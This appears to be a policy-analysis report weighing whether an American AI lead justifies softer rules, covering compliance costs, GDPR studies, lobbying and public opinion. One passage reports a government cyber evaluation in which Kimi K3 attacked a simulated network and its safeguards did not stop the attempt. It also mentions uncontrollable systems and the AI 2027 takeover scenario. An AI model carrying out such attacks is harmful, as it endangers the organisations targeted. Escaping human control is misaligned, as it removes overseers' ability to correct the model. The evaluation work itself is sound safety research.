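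Abiri is therefore right that the lead lasts months, but it has stayed at about seven or eight months, although his figures suggest that it is disappearing. It could also grow. Qi argues that American companies now use their best models to build the next ones while blocking Chinese attempts to learn from those models' outputs. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If an American developer kept up that pace and a Chinese rival stayed at the old one, a lag of eight months would become ten after a year and sixteen after two. Qi acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence of such a split, and Chinese developers can use AI to speed up their research too. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could reach nine months.

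### Does a lead make a country safer?

On the third premise, Abiri looks at three periods. In the near term he worries about mass-produced disinformation and cyberattacks, and he argues that the main remedies (labels showing where a file came from, disclosure duties and legal liability) all depend on regulation. Over the next few years he worries about AI-aided biological weapons, and in the long term about systems that nobody can control or recall. He argues that leading in AI prevents none of these harms and that removing rules makes each more likely.

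A July 2026 test supports part of this. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones in general abilities by an average of only four months since January 2026. An American lead in hacking ability thus gives defenders a few months to prepare.

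AI spreads quickly, which is also a problem for supporters of strict rules. If an American rule keeps a dangerous model off the market, a foreign developer may release an equally dangerous one within a year, so the rule may only delay the harm. Abiri therefore wants governments to coordinate. His case is weakest on the long term, where he relies heavily on *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario of how a race would unfold. Loss of control differs from misuse, because a country that makes its own developers careful removes one source of the danger whatever its rivals do.

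### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Abiri's evidence on the second premise, that rules are a heavy burden, is more mixed than he suggests. He cites British financial companies that raised 15% more money after joining a regulator's sandbox, but companies choose whether to join. He notes that the US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a better-run regulator is faster, but not that its reviews impose no burden. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. And he reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, nearly as long as the whole gap between the US and China.

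People who argue that strict rules hold back growth or technology usually point to Europe. US Vice President JD Vance told Europeans in 2025 that they were "late to the race" because of their regulation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), and the Draghi report also blamed regulation in part. European companies do trail American ones, accounting for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American companies.

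The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, thinks the critics have picked the wrong cause. She names four others:

- The EU's digital market is fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country struggles to expand into the rest.
- Its capital markets are too thin to fund fast growth.
- Its bankruptcy laws are so harsh that founders avoid risks.
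- It has no active policy for attracting foreign engineers.

The dates support Bradford. Amazon and Google started in the 1990s and Facebook in 2004, while the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, so it can't be the reason Europe has no Google. It could still have reduced the number of European start-ups by a tenth, and comparing two economies that differ in so many ways wouldn't reveal a loss of that size.

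Economists who studied the GDPR's effects directly did find losses. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. European start-ups made 17.6% fewer venture deals a week and raised 39.6% less in an average deal, relative to American ones. The comparison accounts for worldwide changes in investors' mood, but part of the effect could be money that moved to the United States, in which case the world lost less investment than Europe did. The study covered only the first months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

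In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps left the store and launches of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the market, they estimated that the law would cut app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The study mostly compared the store before and after the law, so other changes to the store may explain some of the exits. It also did not count the value of the privacy that users gained.

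These studies give reason for concern about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which, like the GDPR, apply to thousands of ordinary companies. They are much less relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those state laws mostly exempt small developers, while even a two-person app company had to comply with the GDPR.

### What the AI Act costs

Published estimates of what the high-risk rules cost range from a few thousand euros per system to several hundred thousand. All of them either predate the final law or repeat figures that do.

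| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | 6–10% of investment in a high-risk system | Compliance and checks for one system |
| Study the Commission ordered, 2021 | Up to 17% of development costs | A wider set of duties for one system |
| Highest figure in circulation | Up to €400,000 | Also a company-wide quality system, built from scratch |

The first two rows come from *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Commission called its figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work. Most developers of medical or banking software already test and document their products, so their extra cost should be lower. The 17% comes from a study led by the think tank CEPS, which estimated compliance costs of about €29,000 a year for an example system that costs €170,000 to develop.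 The Commission's figure differs from this partly because it listed human oversight separately, as an expense for the companies that use the system.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the €400,000 figure alongside the 17%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated the same amount in 2021 for a small company with €10 million in revenue. That is more than twice the cost of developing CEPS's example system. Most of the €400,000 is for a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting products, which CEPS priced at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has none. A company pays this once, plus upkeep, however many products it sells. If the system costs €300,000, a company with 30 products pays €10,000 per product, while a start-up with one product pays the full amount for that product.

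The estimates conflict less than they seem to. A large company with existing procedures probably pays a few percent, while a start-up entering a high-risk field for the first time could pay more for compliance than for the product. For the largest models, compliance takes a smaller share of the budget, as in the 1% estimate that Hacker cited, because paperwork grows much more slowly than training budgets.

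### Can a rule pay for itself?

Environmental rules are the best-studied case of strict regulation in competitive industries. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate in ways that offset some or all of the cost of complying. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to cut emissions may also end up using less fuel. Economists objected that a profit-seeking company would already have found such savings. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information, and that a rule can direct their attention to waste they had overlooked.

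Later research supports a weaker claim. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review found that strict environmental policies have small negative effects on trade, jobs, productivity and the location of factories in the short run, mainly in energy-intensive industries. Factors such as transport costs and the quality of local workers have far more influence on where companies invest. The review also found that regulation leads to more innovation in clean technology, but concluded that the gains don't seem large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated companies. Abiri cites the review for the small effects and the innovation, and elsewhere writes that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it", but that doesn't mean the innovation covers the companies' costs.

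Some AI rules could still produce savings of this kind. Abiri reports that IBM cleared outside data for use 58% faster after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. A duty to test hiring software might likewise reveal errors that would have lost customers. Tests for biological weapons risks seem unlikely to produce similar savings, because a developer earns nothing by preventing an attack. For those risks, the useful finding from environmental research is that the costs were small compared with everything else that decides where an industry grows. That finding may apply only partly to AI, because data centres are as hard to move as steel mills, but a software start-up can register in another country within weeks.

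### Small companies and short delays

The strongest arguments for softer rules concern small companies and speed. Abiri concedes the point about small companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain Wall Street, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage. AI rules with the same effect could strengthen the large developers that governments most want to restrain. But a size threshold can prevent much of this, as the revenue limit in SB 53 does.

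Abiri's evidence on speed supports his opponents, because the American lead is eight months and a one-month delay would use up an eighth of it. The same delay would hardly matter if the lead were ten years.

The effect of a delay depends on whether it holds up a model's release or the research on the next one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, and each must wait 30 days for a government test. Every model comes out 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow even after five years, because researchers work on the next model while testers examine the last. The company loses some sales and some feedback from users, but if the rule also binds its domestic rivals, none of them gains on it.

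A rule that stopped a company from using a new model internally would set it back much more. If the company relies on its newest model to do research, a 30-day wait also slows work on the next model, so the delays add up from one model to the next. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, losing 30 days of progress would be like losing about 57 days at the pace before October 2025. This kind of rule would also do the most to prevent loss of control, since a model can cause that harm inside the company that built it. The worry about leadership is serious with such a rule, and the best answer is probably an agreement with rivals to accept the same delay.

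### Three duties compared

| | Published safety framework | 30-day test before release | Full conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SB 53, RAISE Act | US order of June 2026, if it were compulsory | EU high-risk rules |
| Who complies | A handful of large developers | Frontier developers | Thousands of companies |
| Main work | Write a plan, follow it, report incidents | Give testers access, respond to findings | Manage risks, check data, document the system, design human oversight, prove compliance |
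| Main cost | Staff time | Up to a month of sales | 6–17% of development costs, plus a quality system |
| Delay | Almost none | 30 days at most | Until the paperwork and any inspection are done |

The safety framework is the cheapest requirement. If it takes ten people a full year, at $400,000 each, it costs $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold in SB 53, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Most of those companies published such frameworks before the law required it, so the extra cost is lower still. The same $4 million would be 80% of revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million, which is a good reason to have the threshold.

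A 30-day test costs the developer little money, and the delay depends on how much the test overlaps with those the developer would run anyway. If a developer already spends three weeks checking a finished model before release, and the government starts its test at the same time, the rule adds nine days. The government may spend more than the developer, because it has to hire enough skilled testers to finish on time.

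The growth argument is therefore weakest against the two duties that most directly address catastrophic risk, as long as the test applies only to release. It is much stronger against the high-risk rules, which mostly cover discrimination and product safety.

Even so, a "full conformity assessment" is usually less onerous than it sounds. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), providers of most systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, will assess their own compliance, write the technical documents, sign a declaration and register the system. Only biometric systems in those areas, and AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, need an outside inspector. Because the rules overlap with EU data protection and cybersecurity laws, companies can skip some of the work but also have to show similar things twice.

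The outside inspections could have been the most expensive part because companies might have been unable to get them, a risk that none of the cost estimates counted. As of early 2026, no inspection body had official approval to assess AI under the Act, and the high-risk rules were due that August. For a company that needed an inspection, a rule meant to make its product safer would have kept the product off the market.

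## What besides industrial policy could explain softer or later rules?

A government with a growth plan may loosen a safety rule for unrelated reasons. Companies may have lobbied for the change, a new party may have taken office, regulators may not have been ready, or officials may have doubted the risk. Accidents and public opinion push toward stricter rules. The most useful cases are those where one of these explanations predicts something that a growth goal doesn't.

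| Explanation | What it predicts that a growth goal does not | Best case for telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Changes favour the companies that spend most, even foreign ones | The EU's Digital Omnibus |
| Change of government | A new government drops its predecessor's rules whatever they cost industry | The end of Biden's reporting duty |
| Unready standards and regulators | Only rules that depend on unfinished work are late, and they start once it is done | South Korea's decision on fines in 2027 |
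| Uncertainty about the technology | Rules tighten as evidence of danger arrives | Trump's rejection of the May 2026 draft order |
| Incidents | Rules tighten after an accident, even one that doesn't threaten growth | The EU's ban on "nudification" apps |
| Public opinion | Elected politicians refuse to weaken rules that voters want | The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 |

### What companies spend

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying than they did a few years ago. Eight of the largest spent $36 million in Washington in 2025 before the AI Action Plan, including $13.8 million by Meta, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One cited by the Business and Human Rights Centre. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026).

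The AI laboratories' lobbying spending started lower but is growing faster. Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI almost doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

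Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in election money from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms, about five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Much of the election money goes to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes super PACs that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

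The whole digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from the EU's transparency register, through two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Agence Europe (2026) reported a later count of €73 million for 2026, but it covers only large technology companies, so it doesn't show a fall. Meta leads that list with €10 million, followed by Amazon and Apple.

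Political spending is a poor measure of influence, partly because stricter proposals lead companies to spend more. Lawmakers had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress by October 2026, about half of them to reduce harms. Companies also want different rules. Anthropic, which has increased its spending faster than OpenAI, has asked for stricter export controls and transparency requirements set by law.

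The EU's Digital Omnibus is a better test of lobbying's influence, because Europe's growth agenda is meant to help European companies while the biggest corporate lobbyists in Brussels are American. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that lobbying by large technology companies had largely produced the Omnibus (Business and Human Rights Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026)). If lobbying money had decided the outcome, lawmakers should have first cut the duties on developers of the most powerful models, who are mostly American. Instead, they kept those duties and postponed the high-risk rules, which bind thousands of European companies. The American companies did win some points, such as the fixed dates their lobby group had requested. Lobbying therefore explains some details better than it explains the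 choice of which rules to delay.

### How the idea of a race with China spread

Companies also lobby by persuading officials that their country is in an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American use of the argument to 2017, when China published its New Generation AI Development Plan. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Others have since used the race argument to ask for very different things.

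| Year | Who used the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, before the Senate | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
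| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips |
| 2024 | A campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

The race argument can therefore support either stricter or looser rules. Under Biden, officials who believed in a race to AGI used it to justify restricting chip sales. Under Trump, David Sacks used it to defend selling American chips widely, so that the world would run on American technology.

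Transformer's account has weaknesses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was involved in the events it describes, having financed two of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's views on China. The article also argues that the race is largely a projection, since Chinese planners care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. That is a good argument against the idea of a sprint to AGI, but it doesn't rule out ordinary commercial and military rivalry, which China made explicit in 2017 when it set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030.

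### What the laboratories asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it published 10,068 replies in April. Platformer, a technology newsletter whose author discloses that their partner works at Anthropic, compared four of them in *America crafts an AI action plan*.

| Company | Main requests on rules | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
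| OpenAI (2025) | Voluntary testing, protection from state laws on frontier models, freedom to train on copyrighted material | China would gain from American regulation |
| Google | Federal law in place of state rules on frontier AI, no liability for customers' misuse | Developers can't control how customers use a model |
| Meta | No export controls on models that anyone can download | Chinese models would set the world standard |
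| Anthropic (2025) | Government testing of powerful models, stricter chip controls | Models may soon help people build biological weapons |

OpenAI wanted relief from 781 state bills in exchange for sharing information with the government. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that the leading companies had already promised Biden much of the testing OpenAI now offered. Platformer counted the word "safety" only once in OpenAI's submission, but it appears at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a line about promoting American companies' interests and "pro-growth" policies abroad.

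OpenAI also suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as companies' single "front door" to the government. The new body would run voluntary tests of models, compare American AI with competitors' AI and check foreign models for back doors. Three months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI almost exactly these tasks. OpenAI may have inspired the change, but it may also have guessed what the administration wanted. Its letter begins with a quotation from Trump's January order on AI dominance.

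The laboratories did not get everything they asked for. OpenAI wanted to keep the three country tiers of Biden's diffusion rule with looser limits, while Anthropic wanted the rule tightened, and the Commerce Department abandoned it in May. Officials blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, as Anthropic had asked, then allowed it three months later. After the plan came out, Anthropic welcomed its safety testing but said strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. On permits for data centres, IAPP found that the government went further than commenters had suggested, which suggests it had its own growth motive.

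In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all the replies by type of organization and outlook. They found that Anthropic was almost the only company to argue for safety. Older suppliers such as IBM tended to favour responsible AI, while the frontier laboratories and internet platforms wanted speed. Civil society groups stressed trust and accountability. But the "civil society" category includes trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase, so the study probably understates the gap between business and everyone else.

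### Is lobbying a rival cause or a means?

Company lobbyists are well placed to turn a government's growth goal into changes to particular clauses, but lobbying could also be an independent cause of softer or later rules. If it were only a means of carrying out the government's goal, companies would succeed only when their requests suited that goal. If it were an independent cause, they would also succeed under governments with different goals.

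The American record mostly supports the first account. The technology industry already had excellent access under Biden. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) found that its representatives made up the overwhelming majority of participants in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Yet Biden imposed a binding reporting duty in that period. The industry's access changed less than the government's priorities did. Similarly, Mistral's warnings mattered in France in 2023 because the government had already decided it wanted a national champion.

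Companies had spent years telling officials that national strength required light rules, so lobbying helped create the goal of growth. Treating lobbying and growth as separate causes would therefore count one influence twice. More accurately, companies supplied much of the argument for light rules, and governments were receptive because they wanted growth. Limits on lobbying would weaken this process but not end it, because an economic ministry can make the same argument itself.

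### A change of government

An election can change the rules without any change in economic goals, but this explains fairly little in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed loosening the Act. The European Parliament moved to the right in 2024, and The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that the Patriots for Europe group wanted to go further than the Omnibus. The Parliament still helped restore several protections that the Commission had tried to remove.

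The United States is a harder case because a new party took office with a new growth goal in January 2025. The change to explain is that Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for large training runs in 2025 and didn't replace it that year. Process tracing can help separate the two explanations by working out which steps each one requires, then checking which of them happened.

If the growth goal was the cause, four steps should be visible:

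| Expected step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Officials in charge of growth ask for the repeal | No such request is public, though the 2024 Republican platform said the order hindered innovation |
| Officials weigh the duty's cost before ending it | Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies three days after the repeal |
| The government keeps measures that cost companies little | CAISI continued voluntary tests |
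| Officials reject later duties and cite competition | The Action Plan contained no duty for developers, and Trump rejected a voluntary review in May 2026 because of China |

If the change of party was the cause, the steps are different:

| Expected step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The candidate promises the repeal for partisan reasons | The platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
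| The new president cancels his predecessor's orders whatever their subject | Trump cancelled 78 actions in one day |
| The new government reissues the parts that have no partisan content | It did not reissue the reporting duty |
| It closes the body that its predecessor created | Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute and kept it open |

Party politics explains the repeal better than the growth goal does, because Trump ended the duty before anyone had reviewed what it cost. The growth goal better explains why he didn't reissue the duty, which had no partisan content. A general dislike of regulation is another possible reason, but this administration was willing to tighten chip rules and to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

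DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. But the party had announced the decision the previous year, so R1 can't have caused it. Neither can the AI companies' submissions, which arrived in March, though both came early enough to influence the Action Plan. Even Anthropic, in its letter, asked for compulsory tests only if evidence showed critical national security risks, so the companies put little pressure on the White House to restore a requirement.

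This reconstruction relies on public documents. An internal 2024 memo about the cost of the reporting duty would make the growth explanation for the repeal much stronger.

### Unready regulators and uncertain risks

Missing standards can explain a delay but not a permanent reduction in duties. In the EU, late standards gave lawmakers a reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but not to weaken companies' duty to train staff. South Korea put off fines under its AI Basic Act for a year and will provide a clearer test in 2027. If officials finish the detailed criteria and still don't issue fines, unfinished criteria can't explain the lack of fines.

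Governments may also hesitate to regulate because they don't know how dangerous AI is. Some of Trump's advisers doubted the more extreme warnings. Sriram Krishnan, for example, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. Officials who think a risk is imaginary can oppose rules against it without meaning to trade safety for growth.

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025 were less sure about how large the harms would be than about whether they would happen. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Because "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, the percentages are only a rough guide. The experts rated competition between developers or states among the most severe risks,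 with a 17% chance of catastrophe.

This kind of uncertainty is a reason to collect information, and Biden's reporting duty was an easy way to do so. A government that simply didn't know enough would have kept the duty. By May 2026 Claude Mythos had also removed much of the doubt about cyberattacks, yet Trump rejected the stricter draft order. Uncertainty is a better explanation for the lack of rules on loss of control, a risk that both Chinese and American officials have found hard to judge.

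### Incidents

Incidents have led to tighter rules more reliably than general warnings have. But a government focused on growth also has reason to fear accidents, so either incidents or industrial policy could explain the American cyber checks of 2026. Incidents better explain the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, since the Grok scandal did not threaten any growth target, though the ban also placed little burden on European companies.

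### Why rules lag behind opinion

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slow. These figures show no clear rise, so opinion alone can't explain why the government removed checks in 2025 and added them in 2026.

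The public also ranks its priorities differently from the White House. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Growing the economy mattered to most people, but they seem less convinced that it requires winning an AI race.

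Rules lag partly because neither party can expect to win many votes on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who defends a strict AI bill may gain few supporters and face a well-funded super PAC.

Many people also doubt that the government could regulate AI well. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said it had gone too far. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. People can also think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular law.

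Official consultations do little to close the gap. The 10,068 replies on the Action Plan came from about one American in 34,000. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied earlier consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 comments. None of the three governments made much effort to reach ordinary citizens, and officials did not appear responsive to the comments.

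Companies' influence doesn't seem to come from better evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did in comments on AI rules. The number of citations measures effort, not quality, but it suggests that regulators who want evidence could find it outside industry.

Public opinion appears to have more influence when lawmakers vote openly. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1 despite the industry's spending and the White House's wishes, though senators had other reasons too. By contrast, no legislature voted on the repeal of Biden's order, the FTC's decision to drop its order against Rytr, or the White House's calls to state lawmakers.
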